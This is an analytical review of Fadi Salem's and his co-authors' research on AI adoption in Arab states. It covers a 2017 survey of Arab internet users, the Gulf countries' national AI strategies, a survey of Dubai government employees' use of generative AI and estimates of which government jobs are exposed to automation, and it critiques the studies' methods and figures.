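# Fadi Salem's research on government AI adoption in Arab states

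## Background: the 2017 survey of Arab internet users and the first Gulf AI strategies

Fadi Salem is a researcher on digital government who directs the Policy Research Department of the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), a public policy school in Dubai. Since 2017 he and various co-authors have studied how Arab societies and governments adopt artificial intelligence (AI). They first surveyed internet users across the Arab world, then Dubai government employees about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code, such as ChatGPT), and later technology firms in ten countries. Over the same years several Arab governments, starting with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), published national strategies for developing, using and regulating AI.

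### Salem and his school

Salem studied computer engineering at the University of Aleppo and management at the London School of Economics before taking a doctorate in public policy at Oxford. According to *Fadi Salem*, a profile by his Oxford college, St Antony's, he has also held a research post at the Harvard Kennedy School and a fellowship at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore. At MBRSG he leads the Centre for the Future of Government. The UN Secretary-General appointed him to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration, a UN advisory body. He also co-chairs a UNESCO alliance of public administration schools concerned with AI, and heads the AI chapter of the Digital Government Society. In 2017 his title at MBRSG was Director of Research and Policy Advisory. He collects data on what governments do with technology and advises governments on how to use it.

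The school opened in 2005 as the Dubai School of Government, in cooperation with the Harvard Kennedy School. Its patron is Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, Ruler of Dubai and Vice President and Prime Minister of the UAE. It awards master's degrees in public policy and public administration, trains senior officials and publishes research. Some of its research examines Dubai's own programmes, including a 2016 study of Smart Dubai, the city's digital transformation programme.

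A school under the ruler's patronage studies the ruler's administration and teaches its officials. Who pays for the studies is harder to establish. The school's description of itself in its 2017 report covers its patron and founding partner but not its budget. At least one later project, the regional survey of firms, had outside money from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The 2017 report also has a standard disclaimer that its views are the author's and not necessarily those of the school's trustees or officers, but this settles little. It is sensible to give more weight to findings that are awkward for the government than to findings that flatter it, because the school had less reason to publish the awkward ones.

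### What Arab internet users said about AI in 2017

In *The Arab World Online 2017*, Salem (2017) asked internet users about new technologies, including AI, robots, drones, driverless cars, 3D printing and cryptocurrencies. The report was the third in a series the school had run since 2013. AI took up only a small part of the report, which also covered smartphone use, online spending and passwords.

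According to *The Arab World Online 2017*, a summary on the trade site Digital Marketing Community, the school put the questionnaire online in 22 Arab countries in the third quarter of 2017. It matched each country's share of respondents to its share of the region's internet users. Of the 19,869 people who took part, 9,701 answered every question, including the optional ones.

The Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times reported that 59% of respondents had concerns about AI applications. The survey also gave respondents a list of specific worries, each with an example. Privacy came first at 71%, followed by accidents at 53% and an "ethical" item, with machines causing loss of life as its example, at 51%. Abuse of power or authority was at 48%, and economic harm, such as job losses, was at 46%.

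Oddly, more people worried about privacy than worried about AI at all. Perhaps only those who had already declared a concern saw the list, in which case the 71% would be about 42% of the whole sample. Or perhaps people report worries about a named harm that they do not report when asked a general question. Salem describes the 46% as a share of "users", which favours the second explanation. Because the question is not settled, the ranking of the worries is a safer guide to public concern than the percentages.

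The item on abuse of power is the most relevant to government. Its example was "use of AI in public policy", but Salem's commentary describes the concern as covering business as well as public uses, so respondents who ticked it may have been thinking of a ministry or a bank. The result therefore does not show that 48% of Arab internet users opposed AI in government. Two items on chatbots provide some further evidence. About 53% of respondents objected to bots that push political views online, while respondents were largely positive about bots for customer service, and the item gave government websites as an example. Plausibly, people did not mind a machine answering their questions about a permit and minded much more about AI being used to exercise authority, though the survey did not test this directly.

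Respondents' concerns about AI also differed from their concerns about machines that use it. Physical safety was the top concern for drones (63%) and driverless cars (61%). Only 29% worried about privacy in driverless cars.

The survey's results may not represent Arab publics as a whole. The school worked with Bayt.com, a large Middle Eastern job site, whose staff helped collect the data, and the sample reflects this. Three quarters of respondents were men, a quarter were unemployed, and 77% looked for jobs or career information online at least monthly, a larger share than used the internet for entertainment. Job seekers might worry more than others about losing work to machines, or less if they expected to find work in technology, but the results don't show which.

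The respondents were also older than Arab internet users as a whole. According to Salem, nearly 65% of Arab internet users were aged 15 to 24, but only 46% of his respondents were under 30. Matching the country totals did not correct this or the imbalance between men and women. The internet reached only 42% of the region's population in 2017, so the survey left out most Arabs.

A large sample does not correct these faults. The Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies, a research institute in Doha, interviewed 40,130 people face to face for its 2025 Arab Opinion Index. It selected them at random within regions and districts, giving each person an equal chance of selection, and could therefore state a margin of error of two to three percentage points. A survey of volunteers on a website has no basis for such a margin. Salem's survey can show which worries ranked first among a large and varied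 group of Arab internet users, who were mostly male and often looking for work. This was still useful in 2017 because hardly anyone else had asked.

The figures combine all the countries, which limits their use for any one of them. Egypt supplied 21% of the respondents, Saudi Arabia 14% and the UAE 7% (roughly 1,400 people). The regional average mixes residents of Dubai with residents of Yemen and Sudan, whose governments could not automate much.

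In October 2017, the month the report came out, the UAE appointed Omar Al Olama minister for artificial intelligence. Salem told Khaleej Times that this was an "excellent step, at least for the UAE". He said people worried about AI because it was under-regulated and because neither the public nor governments understood it well, which left much room for misuse. He concluded from the results that governments should create ministries, centres and departments to study how AI would affect society. His praise for the appointment is unsurprising, since he worked at a school under the prime minister's patronage. His remark that governments did not understand the technology well is more interesting because it anticipates the concern with officials' skills that runs through his later work.

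Later surveys are not directly comparable. YouGov (2021) polled 1,008 people in the UAE as part of a 17-market study and found that 29% felt positive about AI, while 57% worried about robots replacing humans completely. In November 2025, the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, surveyed people on whether foreign AI models affect Arab culture, and 73% of respondents thought that AI models influence Arab values. Asked what kind of influence, 55% called it neutral, 36% negative and 9% positive. Most respondents (82%) wanted an AI model made by Arabs, and more would entrust it to researchers (45%) than to governments (36%).

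This is weaker evidence than Salem's. The centre collected answers through social media polls and emailed forms, gives no sample size, and warns against treating the results as representative. It also did not repeat his questions, so the two surveys cannot be used to tell whether Arab worry about AI has risen or fallen since 2017. His list of AI worries did not include dependence on foreign models.

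### Six Gulf strategies

By 2020 the Arab governments best prepared to use AI were those of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. They were richer and further along with digital services than most of their neighbours. That year the consultancy Oxford Insights ranked the world's governments by AI readiness, roughly whether they have the skills, data, infrastructure and rules to use AI well. The UAE ranked 16th, the other five Gulf states between 37th and 54th, Egypt 56th and Yemen 172nd. The Arab Reform Initiative's *AI in the national*, a comparison of five Arab strategies, includes these rankings.

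*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) is the fullest comparison of the Gulf plans. It is not wholly independent either, since Melodena Stephens works at MBRSG, though the other two authors teach in Kuwait and Bahrain. The authors coded six national strategies and related laws and policies up to January 2025. They then examined each state using two political science theories. John Kingdon's "multiple streams" framework holds that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and political will come together. The other, a theory of governance, concerns how far business, universities and civil society share in decisions. The table shows their main findings.

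| State | Main aims of the strategy | Data protection rules | Weak point, according to Albous and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | World leadership in AI by 2031; investment, talent, strong governance | Federal law, 2021 | Small role for civil society, as across the region |
| Saudi Arabia | Global leadership in data and AI; skills, investment, research | Law, 2023 | Too little engagement with local start-ups, researchers and civil society |
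| Qatar | AI in education, employment, business and research; access to data | Law, 2016 | No comprehensive legal framework for AI ethics |
| Oman | A distinct position in advanced technology; AI in key sectors | Law, 2022 | No clear implementation plans or measurable goals |
| Bahrain | Better government services and business efficiency | Law, 2019 | Government-driven, with little political attention |
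| Kuwait | Leadership in AI innovation; human capital | Regulation, 2024, for telecoms and IT providers only | No concrete steps; the state's own data practices fall outside the rules |

The paper describes all six states as having comprehensive strategies in one passage, but describes Bahrain as lacking one in another. Bahrain's plans were clearly the least substantial of the six.

The six governments have broadly similar aims for AI, but on different scales. All of them want it to help diversify their economies, in most cases because they depend on oil and gas. Saudi Arabia wants to export data and AI, and its strategy involves an estimated 75 billion riyals (about $20 billion) of investment. Qatar's government envisions AI in every part of life and business. Bahrain's government is more modest and mostly wants its offices to work better.

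The six Gulf states take a similar approach to regulating AI, which Albous and colleagues call "soft regulation". Governments issue non-binding strategies and ethical principles but pass few binding laws. In January 2025 none of the six had a comprehensive AI law, but they had data protection laws, which limit how organisations may handle personal information, with or without AI. The gap between guidance and binding law was widening. Albous and colleagues counted four new guidance documents on AI from Gulf governments in 2024 and only one new legal provision. All six states had accepted UNESCO's voluntary recommendation on AI ethics, but none had joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty.

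The argument for soft rules is speed, since a government can revise a guideline in weeks and firms can try things out without a licence. Albous and colleagues accept this but warn of "ethicswashing", where a state proclaims principles it has no means or intention of enforcing. Their data partly supports the warning. All six strategies commit to privacy and five commit to accountability, but only those of the UAE, Bahrain and Oman include human oversight and control of AI systems. Bahrain's has the firmest wording, since it rules out using AI to replace human judgment. But the authors found that the political drive behind AI policy was weak in both Bahrain and Oman.

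Plans for AI in public services were uneven. The authors judged that Qatar had gone furthest in connecting strategy to practice, with AI already used in online service platforms such as Metrash and Hukoomi. Bahrain had chatbots. Saudi Arabia's government gave examples such as road safety and disaster management, while Oman and Kuwait had intentions but little detail.

All of this comes from documents, and the authors acknowledge that documents may not match what ministries do. A well-written strategy may have no effect on how a clerk handles a visa application. The authors also measure how much a government cares about a topic partly by how often the topic appears in the text, which favors long and well-drafted strategies.

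### The UAE's strategy and its critics

The UAE comes out best in the comparison. The Arab Reform Initiative dates the UAE's strategy to February 2018, a few months after the minister's appointment, though the version in circulation, which runs to 2031, is from July 2021. The government says it wants to make the country a world leader in AI, as a step towards becoming the best country in the world by 2071, its centenary. It proposes to attract and train specialists and to use AI in government and customer services and on social problems. Its target sectors include health care, education, construction, manufacturing and finance.

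The strategy includes an estimate that AI could add 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) to output, a 26% increase. This estimate assumes that every industry adopts AI to the fullest extent, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

The UAE did more than the other Gulf states to build institutions to support its plan. It has an AI minister, an AI office and an AI council. In 2019 it founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which offers master's and doctoral degrees. UAE researchers developed Jais, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on Arabic and English text. Because Arabic data is scarce, the government also promised a programme of shared, standardised public data for AI developers. Albous and colleagues see a problem, a solution and political will coming together in the UAE more fully than in any other Gulf state. They caution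 that research centres and awards do not guarantee that a policy works.

The UAE's binding rules were further along than those elsewhere in the Gulf, but patchy. Its 2021 data protection law emphasises users' control over their data. In September 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own legal system, adopted the first regulation in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia on processing personal data with autonomous systems, including generative AI. But a financial zone's regulation does not govern the Dubai government departments that Salem and his colleagues went on to study.

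Al Khatib gives a much harsher reading in *Beyond Techwashing*, a 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Al Khatib argues that the UAE's AI policy serves state security and the country's standing abroad, and that the language of progress and public benefit hides this. Much of the argument concerns G42, a company founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018 and chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. One G42 subsidiary works with the Interior Ministry on civil defence, and G42 firms operate in nearly every sector where the UAE applies AI. Al Khatib also cites the use of AI in surveillance and predictive policing, and concludes that it makes little sense to treat industrial policy and security policy as separate.

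The essay mistakenly calls Sheikh Mohammed the AI minister and confuses ToTok, a messaging app suspected of being a spying tool, with TikTok. These errors do not affect the facts about G42's chairman and its state contracts, which show that the same people run much of the country's security and much of its AI industry. That overlap does not prove that security is the purpose of the whole policy, and a small oil exporter has obvious economic reasons to invest in AI. The government's account and Al Khatib's can both be partly true. Which one better describes a given system depends on what data it collects and who may see it, and outsiders have little means of finding out because the guidance is voluntary.

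Al Khatib also notes that the UAE restricts trade unions, and that its penal code forbids anyone to pass government information to an organisation without a licence. In 2022 a newspaper belonging to the deputy prime minister's company dismissed most of its staff after it had reported on public anger over fuel prices. Government employees therefore have few ways to criticise an AI system publicly. This matters for research like Salem's, because an MBRSG questionnaire is one of the few occasions when anyone asks for their views, and they have some reason to be cautious in their answers.

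## How Dubai government employees used generative AI, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, MBRSG began asking Dubai's government employees whether and how they used generative AI. It ran the study with the Dubai Government Human Resources Department. Shaer, Subramani and Salem reported the results in April 2025 in *Generative AI Adoption amongst Dubai Government Employees*. They also interviewed five departmental Chief AI Officers and estimated which government jobs generative AI could automate.

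### Who answered

The researchers invited 47 government entities to take part in an anonymous online survey, and 34 confirmed that they had sent it to their staff. They received 2,480 responses, of which 1,531 were complete. Dubai's government had 59,673 employees at the time, so about 4% of them responded and under 3% finished.

Shaer and colleagues argue that the 4% understates their coverage, because the total includes people whose jobs involve little or no computer work. This is reasonable, but self-selection matters more than the sample's size. Employees chose whether to answer, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day has more reason to do so than someone who has never tried it. Shaer and colleagues do not report how many employees received the link or describe any weighting to correct for who replied. The survey therefore probably overstates how many Dubai government employees used generative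 AI.

More than a third of respondents did not use generative AI, and 9% did not know what it was, so the survey did not attract only enthusiasts. The sample also fits its population better than the 2017 survey's did, because respondents received the questionnaire through their employers rather than a job site. Most respondents were men (63%), more than half were over 40, and about half had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification.

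The study gives conflicting dates for the survey. In one passage it ran from October 2023 to May 2024, and in another it ran for eight months from 23 October, which would take it into June. The summary describes three stages over 12 months, from November 2023 to November 2024. Channel Post MEA's *94% of Dubai Government Staff Optimistic About Generative AI in the Workplace*, a news story on the launch, gives October 2023 to October 2024 for the survey and interviews together. The interviews might explain the longer period, but the summary applies the 12 months to the survey itself.

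This slip matters because people were taking up generative AI quickly, so an answer from October 2023 may describe a different situation from one given a year later. The reported results combine the answers from all stages, so they cannot show whether use rose during the survey.

### How many used it, and how often

Respondents placed themselves on a six-level scale. A beginner had experimented with the tools without fully understanding how to get the result they wanted. An intermediate user used them regularly and comfortably, and an advanced user customised them and understood their limits and biases. An expert claimed to understand deeply how the tools work and to be able to build them into larger systems. The table shows how many people chose each level and how generative AI users answered three other questions.

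| Self-rated level | Share of respondents | Used it at work at least weekly | Formally trained by employer | Highly confident in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 9% | – | – | – |
| Non-user | 27% | – | – | – |
| Beginner | 22% | 35% | 5% | 15% |
| Intermediate | 26% | 60% | 12% | 22% |
| Advanced | 12% | 78% | 16% | 31% |
| Expert | 4% | 84% | 19% | 50% |

The top two levels make up 16% of respondents. The expert row rests on roughly 100 people at most, so its percentages are rough.

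In their summary, Shaer and colleagues write that 36% of respondents were non-users or beginners, but that figure covers only non-users and those unfamiliar with generative AI. Adding the beginners makes it 58%. Middle East AI News repeated the mistake in *Senior managers in Dubai government use GenAI tools weekly*, while Subramani correctly described 64% of respondents as users in Khaleej Times' *33% of Dubai government jobs at risk from AI*. Shaer and colleagues also put the combined share of non-users, beginners and intermediate users at 75%, when it adds up to 84%. Both errors make adoption look more advanced than it was. The corrected figures better support Shaer and colleagues' conclusion that adoption was at an early stage.

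Even 64% is a generous measure of adoption, because it includes anyone who had experimented with a chatbot. Of the beginners, 38% used generative AI at work only once every few months, and another 8% never used it at work. Weekly use is a more useful measure. Based on the combined shares in the table, about 36% of all respondents used generative AI at work at least once a week, including about 15% who used it every day.

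Respondents rated their own expertise, and nobody tested it. They seem to have overrated themselves. Among those who did not know what generative AI was, 69% considered themselves early adopters of technology. About 5% of the self-described experts never used generative AI at work. Shaer and colleagues report that expertise predicts how often people use the tools, but this is partly circular, since regular use is part of the definition of an intermediate user.

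The differences between groups are still plausible. In IT departments, 28.8% of respondents rated themselves advanced or expert, while more than half of those in customer service, legal and administrative work had little or no experience. Each additional level of education was associated with a rise of 0.43 on the six-level scale. Even among engineers and IT specialists, 21% had not tried generative AI.

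The finding on senior managers received more attention than it deserves. Shaer and colleagues report that 64% of them used generative AI at least weekly, which Middle East AI News made its headline. Only 40 senior managers took part in the survey, and the chart's percentages fit a base of about 26, probably because the chart leaves out non-users. The 64% would then be about 17 people. Even if those 26 had been a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 81%. In most other staff groups, over 50% of users also used the tools weekly, so the survey gives little reason to think senior managers were ahead.

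### What they used it for

Employees most often used generative AI to draft emails, create content such as reports and newsletters, and help with research. Shaer and colleagues write that people used it less for these tasks as they became more skilled, with beginners using it for research "around 20% of the time" and experts 12.4% of the time.

Respondents could tick as many tasks as they liked, and these percentages show each task's share of all the ticks, not the share of respondents who ticked it or the time they spent on it. If a beginner ticks five tasks, each makes up 20% of that person's ticks, but if an expert ticks the same five and three more, each makes up only 12.5%, even though the expert still does all five.

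The same fault affects several of the report's comparisons between groups. For example, the report puts concern about AI's environmental impact at 2% among beginners and intermediate users, 3% among advanced users and 5% among experts. But its chart for all users shows 9%, which is impossible if no group exceeded 5%, so the group figures must be shares of all the answers ticked rather than of users.

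Some of the change with expertise is still real. Data analysis rose from 7% of beginners' ticks to 10% of experts', and policy development from about 2% to 5%. If experts ticked more tasks overall, as the authors report, these larger shares mean that a higher proportion of experts than beginners did this work. Experienced users probably added harder tasks to the easy ones. The authors also found that experienced users relied less on ChatGPT, but this may also be partly an effect of counting ticks, since those users used more tools.

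Nearly all users reported some benefit. The most common was saving time (83% of users), followed by better work and higher productivity (46% each). Advanced and expert users were more likely than beginners and intermediate users to say that the quality of their work had improved (67% against 39%) and to report better decisions (52% against 26%). These are users' impressions, as the researchers did not measure anyone's output or time.

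Shaer and colleagues say in one place that 97% of users benefited and in another that 87% did. The 97% matches the chart, where 3% reported no benefit. The 87% seems to come from a different question, which asked whether generative AI would benefit government operations. In response, 51% answered "significantly" and 36% "somewhat".

That question is also the likely source of the report's best-known claim, that 94% of staff were optimistic about generative AI, though the chart supports 87%. According to the report, 6.5% of respondents expected harm, so the 94% may be everyone else, including people who were unsure or expected no effect. The figure also seems to cover only people who used generative AI, since the chart that breaks down the answers by expertise leaves out non-users.

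### Training and guidelines

Among Dubai government employees who used generative AI, 11% had received formal training from their employer. Another 24% had found informal guidance, for example online, while 63% had no training but wanted some, and 6% had no training and didn't want any.

This is the survey's clearest evidence of a capacity gap, meaning that staff lack some of the skills, training or guidance they need to use AI. It is also more trustworthy than the findings on optimism, because it is unflattering to the government that co-sponsored the study and because self-selection probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. People who volunteer for a survey on generative AI are likely to be keener than their colleagues and to have looked harder for training.

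More experienced users were more likely to have had training, but the survey cannot show that the training made them better, because people who were already good at using the tools may have sought out courses. Even among self-described experts, only 19% had formal training and 38% had no training of any kind. Front-line and support staff were slightly less interested in training than others, with 9.3% and 11.7% respectively not wanting any.

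Dubai has since acted on this by announcing a programme to train 50,000 government employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai Launches 'AI+' to Build an AI-Ready Government Workforce*. The programme would cover most of the workforce that Shaer and colleagues counted. The target would matter less than how many employees have completed the training and what they learned.

Awareness of ethical guidelines was also poor, and 59% of users knew of none. Dubai's AI ethics principles were the best known, at 30%, compared with 21% for the UAE's. Only 9% had heard of MBRSG's principles for using generative AI in research and education, a result that is fairly believable because it reflects badly on the school. Managers and supervisors who used generative AI were hardly better informed than their staff, with 57% knowing of no guidelines.

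The authors also report that 82% of senior managers and 89% of advanced and expert users knew of at least one guideline. Both figures overstate awareness because they are calculated from shares of all boxes ticked, not shares of respondents. Someone who knew of four guidelines ticked four boxes, so they counted four times as much as someone who knew of none, who ticked one.

Most users (83%) thought that guidelines on generative AI would have a positive effect on their work. But the question was hypothetical, and it is easy to approve of guidelines before reading them. Users' views on what was acceptable are better evidence that guidelines were needed. When asked about uploading personal content to AI tools, even if it included other people's data or likeness, 67% objected, 14% thought it acceptable and 19% were not sure. A third of users without a firm objection is a lot in a government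 that holds health, police and residency records, though the question did not cover whether anyone had uploaded such content.

Users were also divided on whether it was ethical to replace subcontractors such as translators and designers with AI. About a third accepted it, a slightly larger share objected, and 32% were unsure.

### Trust and accuracy

Most users (63%) had moderate confidence in the accuracy of generative AI's output, while 23% had high confidence and 10% had low confidence. As the table shows, confidence rose steeply with self-rated expertise. This confidence may be justified if skilled users know how to get good answers and spot bad ones. Or people who rate themselves highly may tend to be confident about other things too. To find out which explanation is right, the researchers would have had to give people AI outputs containing errors and see who noticed.

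Shaer and colleagues' chart shows that 67% of technical staff and 65% of supervisors had moderate confidence in the outputs, while only about 9% and 11% had low confidence. Both groups were somewhat less likely than others to have high confidence. In their text, however, Shaer and colleagues misreport the 67% and 65% as the shares with "low" confidence, and they take this as a sign that technical staff understood AI's limits.

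The employees who trusted the outputs most may have been among the least able to check them. High confidence was most common among front-line staff (36%) and support staff (32%). Difficulty understanding how the tools work made up 18% of the problems that front-line staff reported, more than twice the share for technical staff.

Users most often reported problems with inaccurate output (40%), followed by data privacy (32%), biased output (23%) and unreliable performance (22%). Only 17% reported "hallucinations", meaning content that an AI model makes up. Users may have encountered more of these than they recognised, since an invented fact can look like an ordinary mistake or a correct answer.

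Asked separately about their concerns rather than their experiences, 55% of respondents were worried about the quality or availability of data, or how well it represents people. Fewer were concerned about validity (43%), legal issues (40%), ethical issues (40%) and language (35%). The concern about language could reflect how well the tools handled Arabic, though the paper does not discuss this.

### Jobs

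When the survey asked users directly how concerned they were that generative AI might replace or significantly alter human jobs, 55% were at least somewhat concerned and 38% were not concerned at all. When users chose their concerns from a list, however, only 23% picked the item on employment. Asking about jobs directly seems to have led more users to express concern.

Neither figure measures how many respondents feared for their own jobs. The direct question was about human jobs in general, including jobs that AI would change without eliminating. Middle East AI News overstated the 55% by reporting it as concern about "their job security". The 23% is probably closer to the share who saw employment as a pressing worry, and the 55% to the share who would agree there was some reason to worry.

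Non-users answered the direct question almost identically, with 54% concerned. Better-educated users and those in senior positions worried less. Shaer and colleagues suggest that these people expected AI to make them more productive or did not believe the hype, but the survey had no question about reasons.

### What kept others away

The most common barrier for non-users was not knowing where to start (44%). About a third were unsure whether generative AI was relevant to their work, and nearly as many could not find accessible information. Cost and fear of making mistakes came next, at 28% each. Only 16% said the technology was too complex, and 11% said their employer had blocked it.

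An employer could fix most of these obstacles cheaply. Few non-users were opposed in principle, and 87% were at least somewhat interested in learning, mostly to make their work easier. Some were mistaken about what they would need, and 44% listed programming as an essential skill, compared with 34% of users. Non-users also had serious reservations, above all about data privacy violations, which concerned 79%. Training in prompt writing alone would not address that concern, which was reasonable given that a third of users had no firm objection to uploading other people's data.

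### AI use in the UAE since the survey

Respondents were using tools such as Google Bard, since renamed Gemini, so their complaints about accuracy describe much weaker systems than those available in late 2026. The figures on use are also out of date. The findings on training and guidelines may be less dated, because the release of new models does not by itself provide employees with either.

The best recent figures cover the whole country, not just the government. Microsoft (2026) estimated that 64% of the UAE's working-age population used generative AI in the second half of 2025, the highest share in the world. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reported 70.1% for the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17.8% worldwide and 31.3% in the United States. The UAE newspaper Aletihad reported the newest estimate, 73.3% for the second quarter of 2026, in *مايكروسوفت*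 (2026). RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reported 64.3% for second-placed Singapore and 18.8% worldwide.

Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised usage data from its own platforms, not on surveys. It adjusts for differences between countries in devices and operating systems, then scales the result up to everyone aged 15 to 64. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) republishes the estimates and notes that they are especially uncertain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, but does not single out the UAE. The adjustments could still be wrong, and Microsoft sells AI products and benefits if people think their use is widespread. The UAE's lead is large enough that its high rank is probably real, even if the exact percentage is wrong.

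Microsoft's figures cannot be compared with the 64% of users in the Dubai survey to measure growth, and the identical figure for late 2025 is a coincidence. Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, at work or at home, whether they tried a chatbot once or use it all day.

In November 2026, Abigael (2026) reported in *AI used by 85 per cent of UAE workers* that a newer study of more than 5,000 UAE residents had found that 85% of workers used AI. Sirajlive, a Malayalam-language news site, covered the same study and put the share worried about losing their jobs to AI at 67%. That is higher than the 55% among Dubai's government users, but the two studies covered different people and used different questions, so the gap is not evidence that worry has grown.

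In October 2025, Dubai's Human Resources Department and the American University in Dubai began a study of government employees' readiness for generative AI, according to Gulf Today's *Dubai study to find out how ready govt staff are for AI* (2025). The study may provide newer figures for Dubai's own staff.

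## Government jobs exposed to automation, and the advice to Dubai in 2025

Besides running the survey, Shaer and colleagues estimated how many Dubai government employees hold jobs that generative AI could automate. They counted 22,323 highly exposed employees out of 59,673 and reported this as 33% of the workforce, which Khaleej Times put in its headline. But 22,323 is 37% of 59,673. The 33% is close to the share among survey respondents (696 of 2,064, or 34%), so they may have carried it over.

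A job's exposure is an estimate of how much of its work generative AI could do or change. Shaer and colleagues had descriptions of Dubai's government jobs but no exposure scores for the tasks in them, so they used scores from an international index.

### How the authors estimated exposure

The scores come from a 2023 paper by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The paper covers 436 occupations, each with 4 to 14 tasks. Every task has a score from 0 to 1 for its exposure to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

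Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond sorted the occupations by the mean and standard deviation of their task scores. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. An occupation has automation potential, meaning that AI could do the work in a person's place, if its mean is above 0.6 and the mean minus the standard deviation is above 0.5. It has augmentation potential, meaning that AI could help the worker, if its mean is below 0.4 and the mean plus the standard deviation is above 0.5.

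For example, a job with a mean of 0.65 passes the automation test if its standard deviation is 0.10 (0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55), because most of its tasks score high. It fails if the standard deviation is 0.20 (0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45), because some of its tasks would be hard to automate. The ILO authors called jobs with a high mean and a wide spread "the big unknown", since their fate would depend on future technology and policy.

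Shaer and colleagues then matched Dubai's job titles, which the government's Human Resources Department supplied, to the international classification. They could do this only at its broadest level, which has ten groups, such as managers, professionals and clerical support workers. When an entry in the government's records named a department rather than a role, they picked the closest group.

The authors calculated each group's mean exposure score as 1z + 2x + 3y, where z is the share of the group's tasks with low or no exposure, x the share with medium exposure and y the share with high exposure. The score runs from 1, if no task is exposed, to 3, if every task is highly exposed. In the ILO paper, 58% of clerical tasks have medium exposure, 24% have high exposure and the remaining 18% have little or none. The clerical score is therefore 0.18 + 1.16 + 0.72 = 2.06, the highest of any group.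 In the other groups, only 1% to 4% of tasks are highly exposed.

The authors also made a yes-or-no score, with 1 for roles that are highly exposed overall and 0 for all others. The two scores have a correlation of 0.99. No other group is nearly as exposed as clerical workers, so a score of 1 probably means little more than that the person has a clerical job.

The count of 22,323 therefore treats everyone in a highly exposed group alike instead of applying the ILO's automation test to individual Dubai jobs. Yet about three quarters of clerical tasks fall short of high exposure. The ILO paper assessed each occupation separately and found automation potential in 5.5% of employment in high-income countries. A government has a larger share of office workers than a whole economy, so Dubai's figure should be higher, but some of the gap between 5.5% and 37% surely comes from the coarser method.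 Shaer and colleagues acknowledge that task scores for local jobs and more detailed employment data would have been better. It is fairer to say that over a third of Dubai's government employees work in the kind of job where GPT-4 could take over the most tasks than to say that a third of jobs are at risk.

The ILO soon revised its index. According to *Generative AI and Jobs*, a summary by Párraga Pérez (2025) on an EU skills site, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) used Polish labour data, worker surveys and expert reviews in *Generative AI and jobs* to rank occupations on four levels of exposure. They found that about 25% of workers worldwide had jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3% were at the highest level. In a news release carried by eTrade for all, the ILO again ranked clerical work as the most exposed and said that exposure had grown in some highly digitised jobs, including in media.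 UN News (2025) reported that the ILO expected AI to transform jobs more often than replace them. A new estimate for Dubai would probably still rank clerks as the most exposed, but it might show more exposure among staff whose work is mostly digital.

### Who holds the exposed jobs

Shaer and colleagues next asked which employees were likely to be in highly exposed roles. They ran a logistic regression on 1,157 survey respondents to estimate how the odds of being in such a role change with one characteristic while the others stay the same. The coefficient for education is −1.528, and raising *e* to that power gives an odds ratio of 0.217, so each additional level of education is associated with 78% lower odds.

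| Characteristic | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Odds of a highly exposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each additional level of education | −1.528 | 0.217 | 78% lower |
| Highly rather than minimally quantitative field | −1.425 | 0.241 | 76% lower |
| Somewhat rather than minimally quantitative field | −0.164 | 0.849 | No significant difference |
| Male rather than female | −0.633 | 0.531 | 47% lower |
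| Each older age group | −0.240 | 0.787 | 21% lower |

The main text reports that the odds fall by 0.63 for men, but 0.63 is the coefficient without its minus sign. The correct figure is 47%. One table also mislabels the coefficients as "odds ratios", though the appendix gives the correct odds ratios.

Percentages of odds are easy to misread as percentages of probability. The coefficients imply that a woman aged 35 to 39 with a bachelor's degree in a minimally quantitative field had a 60% chance of being in a highly exposed role, compared with 45% for a man of the same age and education. The woman's chance would be 88% with only a high school diploma and 25% with a master's degree.

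The authors assumed that every step up in education has the same effect. When they dropped this assumption, a bachelor's degree was associated with 87% lower odds than a high school diploma, and a master's with about 63% lower odds than a bachelor's. They also tested the age groups separately. None differed significantly from the youngest, but this result is uninformative because the youngest group, aged 18 to 22, included almost nobody.

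The model classified 79% of respondents correctly but missed half of those in highly exposed roles, so many people in these jobs evidently do not fit the profile.

The larger limitation is that exposure depends entirely on a person's role. Two people in the same role have the same score, whatever they studied and however good they are at their work. A clerk who earns a master's degree but stays in the same post keeps the same score. The regressions therefore show who holds which jobs, not who will lose them. People with more education are less often in clerical posts, as expected, since these posts usually require less schooling than professional ones.

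This also explains the result for women, which Shaer and colleagues say needs more research. If the score depends only on the role, women must score higher because more of them hold highly exposed roles. UN News gives the same explanation for the worldwide pattern, saying that women are overrepresented in clerical and administrative work. In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs are in the ILO's highest-risk category, compared with 3.5% of men's. The Dubai data cannot show why women hold more of these posts. Women in the survey were as well educated as men, though slightly less likely to have studied quantitative subjects.

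The authors were puzzled that people with quantitative degrees seemed safer, since generative AI is good at programming and data analysis. They suggest that such work still needs skilled oversight. But the method could hardly have detected a risk to programmers, because it gives everyone in a technical job the same score, whether they write software or maintain equipment. Better AI is more likely to overturn the finding about quantitative degrees than any other. The authors warn that tasks they classed as suitable for augmentation may become open to automation as models improve.

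They also raise the possibility that degrees work mainly as a filter for a limited number of safe jobs. If so, retraining more people in the same skills would increase competition for those jobs without creating more of them.

### What five Chief AI Officers said

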